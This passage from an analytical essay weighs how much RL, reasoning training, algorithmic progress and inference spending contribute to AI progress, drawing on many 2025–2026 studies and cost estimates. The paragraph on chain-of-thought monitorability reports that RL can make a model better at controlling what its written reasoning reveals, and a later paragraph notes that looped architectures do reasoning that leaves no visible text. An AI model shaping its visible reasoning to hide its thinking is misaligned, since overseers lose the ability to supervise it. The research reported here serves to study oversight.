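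Ord's account leaves some room for RL to make new tasks possible. In one of his examples, RL let a model make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer, and he thinks those longer chains produced most of the gain. Epoch AI largely agrees, since harder tasks often need more steps. But Ord treats RL mainly as a way to get more out of inference, while Epoch AI sees the new tasks as a further benefit of RL that his slopes leave out.

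One way to test the claim is to give the old model many attempts and see whether it ever succeeds. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, did this with up to 1,024 attempts per problem, before and after RL on mathematics. On a reasoning task called BoxNet, RL raised the single-attempt success rate of Alibaba's Qwen model from 3.8% to 9.9%. It also raised the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%, so the trained model solved some problems that the old one had failed on every attempt.

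The opposite was more common, especially in mathematics. The trained model did better on one attempt but solved fewer problems when given 1,024 attempts. When the researchers added 5,000 coding problems to the 48,000 in mathematics, the effect on coverage of CodeContests, a set of programming problems, reversed. Their explanation is that RL makes some ways of solving a problem more likely and others less likely. If the only method that works on a problem was rare before training, RL may make it common enough to find or nearly eliminate it.

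Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on human chess games and then used RL on chess puzzles (*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*). On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favored. On hard puzzles, it sometimes strengthened correct moves that the model had given less than a 5% chance, but it also strengthened wrong ones.

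So the argument from new tasks holds for some tasks but not others. These experiments don't settle whether it holds for frontier models, because drawing 1,024 short answers uses compute differently from thinking 1,024 times as long, and many of the tasks Epoch AI has in mind take an agent hours of work.

### Is there a stable slope?

Research from 2026 supports the idea that scores follow a regular curve as compute grows within one training setup, but it doesn't support applying the same slope to other setups. The clearest evidence comes from Cheng, Huang and colleagues, who fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of two RL runs. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable over that range. The researchers then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the total compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line. The run that also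 included coding problems began to level off, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. Predictions for coding and planning tests were less reliable than those for mathematics.

Doubling compute adds only 0.3 OOMs. If two curves that both fit the data diverge within a third of an OOM, the data can't be used to predict much about the next six OOMs.

Companies have reported straighter lines. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the launch post for a reasoning model, shows success on the training problems rising steadily with the logarithm of RL steps, both for one attempt and for the best of 16. Accuracy on tasks outside the training set rose too. But Meta, like Microsoft AI, counts steps, which don't each take the same amount of compute. Muse Spark first improved by thinking longer. It then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens because the training penalized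 long answers, and later its answers grew again. Converting the gain from a tenfold increase in steps into the gain from a tenfold increase in compute would require knowing the length of those answers.

How a lab spends its RL compute also changes the slope. The number of attempts in a run is the number of problems per update, times the attempts per problem, times the number of updates. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) varied all three on three base models, using about 120,000 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips. Models given few attempts per problem improved quickly and then stalled, while those given more started slowly but kept improving for longer. The best number of attempts per problem therefore rose with the budget, but only up to a point. In one set of experiments that tried as many as 2,048 attempts per problem, 512 remained the better choice. The researchers think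 such a limit is to be expected when the model and the set of problems are fixed, because extra attempts can't make up for a lack of new material.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on mathematics. Larger models learned more from the same compute and data, but this advantage tended to level off as models grew.

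Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) got a steadier slope by changing the measure of performance. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, they trained agents in two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. Average game scores didn't extrapolate well, so they had each pair of agents play the same levels, counted the higher scorer as the winner, and turned the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. The best rating for a given compute budget rose by 241 points per OOM in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, and this trend predicted ratings well up to two OOMs beyond the data. On the usual Elo scale, either figure means that an agent beats one with a tenth of its compute on about 80% of levels.

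That's about as close as this research comes to a stable slope. It comes from small agents that learned games without pretraining. Even there, the best model size in Craftax didn't always grow with compute, and Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting scaling laws in arbitrary RL environments.

For language models, the most useful result may be that the slope depends on pretraining. Shen and colleagues combined different amounts of pretraining and RL in their chess models, which had up to a billion parameters, and fitted

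$$R = f(L) + g(N, T)\,(\log_{10} C_{RL} - \log_{10} C_{ref})$$

Here R is the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt, L is the loss after pretraining, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C_ref is a fixed reference level of RL compute. The slope, g, is the gain from a tenfold increase in RL compute. It rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of T, and to a lesser extent with model size. The researchers saw the same pattern in mathematics, using 14 checkpoints of a billion-parameter language model taken after 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of training. They regard the formula as a local trend because the slope shrinks as a model nears a perfect score on the test.

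This matters for how a lab should divide its budget. Suppose, as Ord's rates imply, that an OOM of pretraining is always worth three OOMs of RL. With T now standing for pretraining compute and K for the total budget, the lab wants to maximize

$$3 \log T + \log (K - T)$$

The maximum is at T = ¾K, so a quarter of the compute should go to RL, whatever the budget. Even very poor returns to RL would therefore justify giving it a substantial share, though less than the half that xAI gave it for Grok 4.

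In the chess experiments, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew, for the model with 20 million parameters. At small budgets, it is better to keep pretraining, because RL on a weak model achieves little. At larger budgets, the model is stronger and improves more with each OOM of RL. If frontier models behave the same way, part of the benefit of more pretraining is that it makes RL work better, and a calculation that scales up RL a millionfold on an unchanged base model leaves that out.

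## Converting reasoning gains into equivalent training compute

To put reasoning models in the same count as GPT-3 and GPT-4, a forecaster has to express their improvement in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of pretraining compute. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, which Davidson and colleagues had already applied to older techniques such as chain of thought. It is the factor by which pretraining compute would have had to increase for the old kind of model to score as well as the new one. In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated a gain of roughly tenfold for early reasoning models. That is one OOM, or about a year of growth in Aschenbrenner's base effective compute, from a change that probably added less than 20% to training compute.

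### How the conversion works

The method has four steps:

1. Collect the training compute and benchmark scores of a family of ordinary models, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
2. Fit an S-curve, f, that turns pretraining compute into a predicted score.
3. Find the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score.
4. Divide by the compute of the reasoning model's non-reasoning counterpart.

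As a formula,

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{f^{-1}(S_{\text{reasoning}})}{C_{\text{base}}}$$

Here is an example with invented numbers. Let the curve be

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + (C_{50}/C)^{\beta}}$$

where C₅₀ is the compute at which this family gets half the questions right and β sets the steepness. Take C₅₀ = 10²⁵ FLOP and β = 0.5. The base model used 10²⁵ FLOP, so it scores 50%. Its reasoning version scores 76%. The compute that matches this score is

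$$C = C_{50} \left(\frac{S}{1-S}\right)^{1/\beta} = 10^{25} \times \left(\frac{0.76}{0.24}\right)^{2} \approx 10^{26}$$

so the gain is a factor of 10. Other scores on the same curve give very different answers:

| Reasoning model's score (invented) | Matching pretraining compute, in FLOP | Compute-equivalent gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 |
| 76% | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 10 |
| 90% | 8.1 × 10²⁶ | 81 |
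| 95% | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 360 |
| 98% | 2.4 × 10²⁸ | 2,400 |

Raising a benchmark score from 95% to 98% adds 0.8 OOMs, more than twice as much as raising it from 50% to 60%. A handful of questions can therefore change the result a lot when scores are near the top.

No lab could do the pretraining runs that the larger figures imply, either. As Epoch AI points out, there isn't enough text for a run many OOMs bigger than Grok 4's, and synthetic data would probably change the curve.

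### A factor of ten, with a wide range

Epoch AI estimates o1's gain over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond at about 9x. It repeated the calculation with several versions of o1 and o3 on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark and on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME. It also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimated gains ranged from about 1x to 100x, or zero to two OOMs, with a central estimate near 10x.

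Some of this spread comes from differences between the tests. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Some of it may come from wrong pairings, since companies don't always reveal which base model they used. For example, OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. For the Claude pair, Epoch AI assumed that 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training, because Anthropic describes 3.7 without its thinking mode as an upgraded 3.5.

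DeepSeek doesn't give a clean comparison, even though it published so much, because it trained V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier version of R1. The "non-reasoning" model therefore already contained some of the gain from reasoning. DeepSeek, Qwen and Grok also each had too few models with known compute and scores to fit a good curve.

The fitted curve biases the estimates downward because later GPT models had better algorithms as well as more compute, so their scores rose faster than compute alone would have raised them. If the true β for compute alone in the invented example were one third instead of one half, reaching 76% would take 32 times the base model's compute instead of 10 times. Leaked test questions could also distort the scores and bias the estimates up or down, depending on which models were trained on them.

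Epoch AI compared reasoning and non-reasoning models across its benchmark collection to see how widely reasoning helped. About 10% of the tests showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. Scores barely changed on a creative-writing test and on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where someone took a photo. Epoch AI suspects that reasoning helps most where a program can check the answer, but this doesn't explain the result on AidanBench, which asks for creative, open-ended answers. On that test, o1 did better than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had probably trained with more compute.

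The 10% figure probably understates how much ordinary work gained nothing, because benchmark designers favor questions with checkable answers, and labs can most easily train reasoning models on those questions.

### How much came from training, and how much from thinking longer?

Users can run Claude 3.7 Sonnet with or without extended thinking, which makes it possible to split the gain. Epoch AI credited reasoning training with the improvement from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, and thinking time with the rest. The two contributions were roughly equal on a logarithmic scale, so if the whole gain is a factor of 10, each is a factor of about 3.2.

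Ord reanalyzed the same data that October and found a much less even split. He drew a trend line through 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different output lengths, then measured how far 3.5 Sonnet fell below that line at its own output length. This gap is the gain from training at the same number of tokens, while the rise along the line is the gain from longer output.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer output | Share from longer output |
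| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Epoch AI and Ord disagree mainly because 3.7 Sonnet still works through problems in its visible answer when extended thinking is off, using two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI mentions this as a source of uncertainty but still attributes the resulting gain to training, while Ord attributes it to inference.

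On MATH, longer output added 28 points over a roughly 30-fold increase in tokens, or about 19 points per OOM. By this rough calculation, writing two to three times as much should be worth 6 to 9 points. Adding Ord's 6 points for training puts 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking 12 to 15 points ahead of 3.5 Sonnet. That is 34% to 44% of the total gain, not far from Epoch AI's figure of half. Without the extra tokens, the share falls to 18%.

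The two analyses also use different units, with Ord splitting percentage points and Epoch AI splitting OOMs of equivalent compute. Near the bottom of an S-curve, a few points can represent a lot of compute. If 3.5 Sonnet scored 5% on Mock AIME (an invented figure), the training would have raised it to 9% and longer output to 54%. Training's share of the gain would be 8% in percentage points but 20% measured along the S-curve. Ord acknowledges that a straight line can't hold for scores so close to zero, but finds that longer output contributes most of the gain with any S-curve he might fit.

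Both splits leave out a fourth case, in which 3.5 Sonnet writes 30 times as much without any reasoning training. If it could use the extra tokens as well as 3.7 Sonnet does, the training would add only 6 points on MATH. If it couldn't use them at all, the entire 34-point gain would depend on the training. Ord writes that reinforcement learning (RL) taught the model to make productive use of the longer chains, so the second possibility is probably closer to the truth. Longer output can account for 82% of the gain even if almost none of the gain would have happened without RL. Ord's percentages are useful for working out what an answer costs, but a lab can't use them to estimate how much it would lose by skipping RL.

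They also come from one company's models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* explains that a comparison across many companies runs into a similar difficulty, because longer thinking, heavier use of RL and models that produce reasoning tokens all arrived within a few months. Progress sped up around then on three of its four measures of capability. On the fourth, built from a coding test called WeirdML V2, progress stayed linear. That test gives models five attempts and no outside tools, which isn't the kind of work that recent RL has concentrated on.

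### One gain, several columns

Suppose reasoning training adds 20% to a model's training compute, and the model then scores as well as one trained with ten times the original compute. In a count of effective compute, 0.08 OOMs of that gain are recorded as compute and the remaining 0.92 as efficiency. By Ord's split, most of the 0.92 comes from the model using far more compute on each question, not from efficiency in the ordinary sense. It is recorded as efficiency because a count of training compute has no other category for it.

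Double counting is possible here, as it was with chain of thought. A 30-fold increase in output is about 1.5 OOMs of inference, or 1.0 effective OOM at Ord's weight of 0.7, which is as large as the whole compute-equivalent gain. A forecaster who enters both the inference and the gain counts the improvement twice, and adding a trend in algorithmic efficiency that includes reasoning models would count it a third time. To avoid this, the forecaster can compare models at equal output length and give inference its own column, or leave longer answers in the efficiency column and drop the inference column.

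Double counting can also occur between compute and algorithms. A February 2026 essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, describes a hypothetical company whose chips run at 60% of their peak speed during training. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck and the rate falls to 40%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. They could call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but anyone who estimated compute by multiplying the number of chips by their usual speed has already counted it.

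The essay puts reasoning in a separate category of changes that can't really be measured as efficiency. This is right for tasks where ordinary models' scores level off below the reasoning model's, because no amount of pretraining would close the gap and the compute-equivalent gain is undefined. On GPQA and AIME, the older models were still improving with scale, so the conversion at least makes sense.

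### From 3 to 60 times a year

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ from one another by more than the gain from reasoning. Epoch AI collects several of them in a 2026 review. Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 3 each year, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker got the same figure in 2025 using a different model. Another 2025 study by Ho and colleagues estimated a factor of 6 per year with its main method, and 10 and 20 with two others. The highest figure comes from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16 to 60.

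| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | OOMs over four years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.9 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3 | 1.9 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | Mostly pretraining | 6 | 3.1 |
| MIRI, median | Pretraining and post-training, 2023–2025 | 16 | 4.8 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Pretraining and post-training, 2023–2025 | about 60 | 7.0 |

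Aschenbrenner's best guess for the four years to the end of 2027 was about 2 OOMs, which matches the low end. Using the top figure instead would raise his total from 5 OOMs to 10.

The estimates hold different things fixed. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study covers only pretraining, so it misses gains from reasoning. MIRI fixes a score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and measures how fast the least training compute used to reach it fell over time. Because this method compares only training compute, a model looks more efficient if it reaches the score by using more compute at inference, or if it is a small model that was trained on a larger one's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute.

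MIRI calls this "catch-up" progress, a fall in the compute needed to do something that another model can already do. Its multiplier is too high for forecasting what the best model will do in 2027, because somebody still has to train the larger model.

The arrival of reasoning models was also a one-time change, so the rate for 2023–2025 could be misleading for 2026 and 2027. At 16 times a year, the gain over two years is 256-fold. Removing a factor of 10 for that change leaves 26-fold, or about 5 times a year. The same adjustment lowers a rate of 60 times a year to 19. These figures are only illustrative, because the factor of 10 is uncertain and labs may find other improvements as large.

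Each estimate is also very uncertain. With updated data, the 95% interval for the 2024 study's factor of 3 runs from 1.5 to 64. Short gaps between releases can produce absurd rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Over a full year, that rate would compound to a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million. Epoch AI also concedes that one of these statistical models wrongly treats every lab's software as equally good at a given date, which could make its estimated rate badly wrong. Epoch AI's best guess, including post-training, is a factor of 10 per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

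Experiments on small models suggest a lower rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with public recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, in many combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data multiplied compute efficiency by 12.0 and better model recipes by 3.7. Together they multiplied it by 44 in six years, or by about 1.9 a year.

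*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reaches a similar rate from a different comparison. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and seven years later a small public model called nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, a 600-fold drop. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of about 6, which leaves 100 for software and data, or about 1.9 a year. The essay attributes less than a factor of 10 since 2018 to core algorithms other than the Transformer, the network design behind current language models. Its author has no experience training such models and calls the breakdown a quick sanity check. Still, two small-scale comparisons now give rates well below Epoch AI's guess. Neither covers reasoning models, and the rates might differ for larger models.

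### Innovations that pay off only at scale

Some algorithms help more as the training run gets bigger. According to Epoch AI, Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, the older design it replaced. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of over 20,000-fold, or 2.23-fold a year, mostly from the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the 20,000-fold figure depends on the trend holding for five more OOMs.

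Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, describes a similar divide. On a model with 165 million parameters, three techniques that work at any size gave a combined gain of about 3.5, measured by pretraining loss. Josephson credits techniques that need a lot of compute with gains of 10 to 50 or more, but those figures come mainly from published work rather than the same experiments.

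This creates a problem for any forecast that adds OOMs of compute to OOMs of efficiency, because part of the measured efficiency gain comes from the growth in compute. If labs had switched to the Transformer and then made no further algorithmic improvements, measured efficiency would still have risen every year as their training runs grew.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses made-up numbers to show how a company could measure how much of an efficiency gain depends on scale. The company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and better algorithms in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the usual calculation gives an efficiency gain of 3.3. The company then trains a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2025 algorithms would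 need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this smaller model, so the gain at the old scale is 2.5.

The usual calculation attributes 0.48 OOMs to compute and 0.52 to algorithms. If compute had not grown, the company would have gained only 0.40 OOMs, all from algorithms. Davidson expects the difference between the two figures for algorithms to be small when companies compare models a few months apart. But it can build up over a decade, so a forecaster who expects compute growth to slow should expect efficiency growth to slow a little too.

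Reasoning training is probably one of these techniques. Epoch AI thinks it would have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. This fits the chess experiments, in which RL helped better-pretrained models more. Epoch AI measured the factor of 10 on base models like GPT-4o, and there's no reason for it to stay the same when the base model improves.

### Models that answer without written reasoning

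Base models did improve in 2026, and one sign of it is how well newer models perform when they have to answer immediately. In September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's model on 37 benchmarks without any written reasoning ("CoT" is chain of thought). The researchers instructed it not to plan or check its work and confirmed that it used no hidden reasoning tokens. They compared its scores with earlier results for GPT-5.5:

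| Benchmark, no written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | 64% | 89% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

A model that scores 89% on GPQA Diamond without thinking can gain at most 11 points from thinking. In a calculation like Ord's, longer output would therefore have to account for a small share of the gain on that benchmark, but it could still account for a large share on Sudoku.

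The researchers also estimated the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. They put it at roughly 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. Their earlier paper, *Think Fast*, gave a median forecast that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028. The UK's AI Security Institute separately got 30 minutes on mathematics.

These horizons are much less certain than the scores. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and fitting the usual curve to the 31 that call for short answers gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. The researchers thought this was too high, so they added ten imaginary benchmarks of longer tasks and assumed the model would fail them all, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks on which scores hardly varied gave 9 minutes. The interval for GPT-5.5 runs from under a minute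 to about an hour. The two models also received different instructions, though wording alone seems unlikely to have raised the ARC-AGI-2 score from 1% to 55%.

A high score without written reasoning doesn't by itself show better pretraining, because RL can also improve a model's immediate answers. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues examined the training stages separately to learn whether people will still be able to supervise models by reading their reasoning. Models whose base versions predicted text better were also better at reasoning without writing it down, and some architecture changes improved this ability too. RL and training on model-generated data, by contrast, could make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning shows. The link between text prediction and unwritten reasoning is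 fairly direct evidence that pretraining still adds to problem-solving ability in the era of reasoning models.

OpenAI's loss curve is a more direct measure of pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss, or log-perplexity, on code that OpenAI kept out of training. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argues that most other techniques only harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

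The flat part of the chart is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Pachocki's argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 is clearly more capable, so OpenAI's progress between the two came mostly from post-training and reasoning. From GPT-5.3 onward, the base models improved quickly as well. Mowshowitz also reports Ord's concern that the chart's shape could be a measurement artifact, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges the test set is small.

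If the acceleration is real, it may be partly a recovery. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power all at once. In that case the recent slope won't last. The chart can't show whether this explanation is right because it plots loss against release dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see loss plotted against training FLOP instead, which would show how much of the improvement came from bigger runs and how much from better methods.

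Some architectures make reasoning compute harder to count. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes each token through some of its layers more than once. Such a model uses more than 2 FLOP per parameter on each token, and none of the extra computation appears as text. A forecaster who measured reasoning by counting tokens would miss it and attribute the whole gain to training.

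## A one-off cost and a cost paid at every use

An order of magnitude (OOM) of training and an OOM of inference can improve a model by similar amounts, but they lead to very different bills. A developer pays for training once, however many people use the model, and pays for inference every time somebody uses it. If training costs F, each use costs c, and people use the model n times, the average cost of a use is

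$$\frac{F}{n} + c$$

Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and one cent per use. Its developer can train a successor with ten times the compute, or let the existing model write 30 times as many tokens per answer. At Ord's weight of 0.7 for inference, the two options improve performance about equally. The bigger training run costs $1 billion. Under the Chinchilla rule, it also produces a model 3.2 times as large, which raises the cost of each use to about three cents. The longer answers need no new training but cost 30 cents each.

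| Number of uses | Original model, per use | Ten times the training | 30 times the tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | $0.11 | $1.03 | $0.40 |
| 10 billion | $0.02 | $0.13 | $0.31 |
| 100 billion | $0.011 | $0.042 | $0.301 |
| 1 trillion | $0.010 | $0.033 | $0.300 |

The bigger training run and the longer answers cost the same in total at about 3.4 billion uses. At 100 billion uses, the total is $4.2 billion with the bigger training run and $30 billion with the longer answers. For a single hard question, though, a longer answer costs an extra 29 cents, while the bigger training run costs an extra $900 million. A developer can also save longer answers for the questions that need them. If one question in 30 gets a longer answer, the average cost of inference only doubles.

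A sum of effective OOMs can't show any of this, because the number of uses doesn't appear in it.

### Ord's case for a lasting burden

Ord attributed most of the gain from reasoning training to longer output, which was up to 30 times as long for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He argued that the resulting cost "can't be made up in volume". The major companies were already starting to use more compute for serving customers than for training. If reinforcement learning (RL) helps mainly by making longer output useful, each further improvement raises the price of every later use.

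In December 2025, Ord extended the argument to agents in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He estimates that over seven years, the parameter count of the leading models grew 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generate per task grew 100,000-fold. If compute per token is proportional to parameter count, inference compute per task grew by 8.6 OOMs. Meanwhile, the length of the tasks grew by three or four OOMs, from a few seconds of human work to a few hours. Better algorithms and cheaper chips would have had to reduce costs by about five OOMs to keep the cost of an hour's work constant.

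Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of completing a task at its time horizon, divided by the time a human would take. He reads these costs off a METR chart of time horizon against spending. A human's line on this chart is nearly straight, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. Each agent's curve rises quickly and then flattens. Ord calls the point with the lowest hourly cost the "sweet spot". The plateau starts at the "saturation point", which he defines as the point where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the time horizon by only 1%.

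| Worker | Point on the curve | Cost per hour of human work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human engineer | Best rate | $120 |
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | 1.5-hour tasks | $350 |

At these rates, GPT-5 costs about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one, so a task 2.7 times as long costs about 25 times as much. The agent also fails half of the tasks at its time horizon.

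Ord also found that agents with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. He regards this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, part of the growth in time horizons comes from spending that can't continue, and practical use will fall further behind what is possible in principle.

The evidence is weaker than the argument. The chart covers few models, and Ord didn't plot hourly cost against release date, the relationship he is asking about. METR estimated the prices of o3 and GPT-5 from o1's price, and Ord suspects that this made these estimates several times too high.

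Dividing the spending on METR's chart by a model's time horizon also overstates what a typical task of that length costs. The spending is a cap that applies to every task, and it has to be high enough to pay for tasks much longer than the horizon, because the horizon depends partly on the model's successes at those tasks.

### How fast the price of a fixed ability falls

Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that inference costs might be a temporary burden. All the models Ord analyzed were state of the art when they came out, so his analysis doesn't measure how much cheaper the same performance becomes later. Developers can train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's reasoning, produce each token with less computation, and teach models to reason more concisely, and chips also get cheaper.

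Its main example is the FrontierMath comparison, in which the tokens needed for the same score fell from 43 million in April 2025 to about 5 million that December. Tokens from the newer model were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold, which is equivalent to about fivefold over a full year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At the faster rate, software that an AI can first build for $50,000 costs $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. At the slower rate, it costs $2,000 after two years.

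Epoch AI also gives reasons why the decline might slow or be partly an illusion. A model below a certain size probably can't be a good general agent, no matter how its developer trains it. Small models that imitate larger ones tend to be more brittle, and the price data come from benchmarks, where these models do disproportionately well.

A larger dataset gives similar rates. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. For models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 on OTIS Mock AIME. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimated factor is 4.7, but the 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the data don't rule out a rise in cost.

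They found that the cost of running the best available model, by contrast, rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The two findings are compatible. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, reaching that score costs ten times as much as reaching the old one did.

The results from Gundlach and colleagues also suggest how much of recent progress came from spending more. When they held the cost of running each benchmark constant, scores improved only about half as fast on GPQA Diamond, but only about 15% more slowly on Mock AIME. Ord credited longer output with 92% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain on Mock AIME. Both Mock AIME results can be right, because the longer output soon became cheap. At one point, $0.10 bought about the same score as $1.00 had three months earlier.

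Some of the fall in prices comes from competition between sellers. To exclude this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which sell at close to cost because anyone can run them. Prices for these models fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on GPQA Diamond. They divide this by 1.43 to account for cheaper hardware, which leaves a factor of 3.2 for better algorithms. That adjustment is slightly too large, because the hardware trend they cite, a 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar, is a factor of 1.3. Dividing by 1.3 instead gives 3.5.

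This is close to the rate at which algorithms reduce pretraining compute, about 2.7 times a year in the estimate that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses for comparison. When better training methods let a small model match an older, larger one, both training and inference take less compute. Adding the whole fall in inference prices to a forecast that already has a column for algorithmic efficiency would therefore be another double count.

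### Prices in late 2026

The newest estimate is faster. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) measured the cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, which is a factor of 13 a year, or 1.1 OOMs. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, explain that the method uses the cheapest way to reach each score at each date. By their comparison, the price of computing fell only a sixth as fast.

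Their leading example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. Reaching it cost about $0.30 per question with a model they call o3, released on 31 January 2025, though that was the release date of the smaller o3-mini. In mid-2026 it cost $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, gives the fall as roughly 725-fold. The example is far from typical, since a price falling 13-fold a year would have fallen only about 45-fold in that time.

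New abilities get cheaper fastest, which probably explains the difference. 爱范儿's *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's article about the study, reports that the price of reaching a score falls 66% a quarter, or about 75-fold a year, just after that score becomes state of the art, and that the decline slows after two years. Gundlach and colleagues had found the same pattern on GPQA Diamond, where prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. The average rate would therefore overestimate how long a new ability stays expensive.

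The prices businesses pay have fallen more slowly. Fortune (2026) cites data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that the average price American companies paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September. That is a rate of roughly a factor of three a year, measured from a peak in March. Part of the drop came from companies moving to cheaper models, as the share of usage going to frontier models fell from 53% to 45% in about a month. Companies also spend much of the saving on better models and longer tasks instead of buying 2025's level of performance at 2026's price, so their bills are a poor measure of the price of a fixed ability.

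### Bigger tasks, or more spending on the same task?

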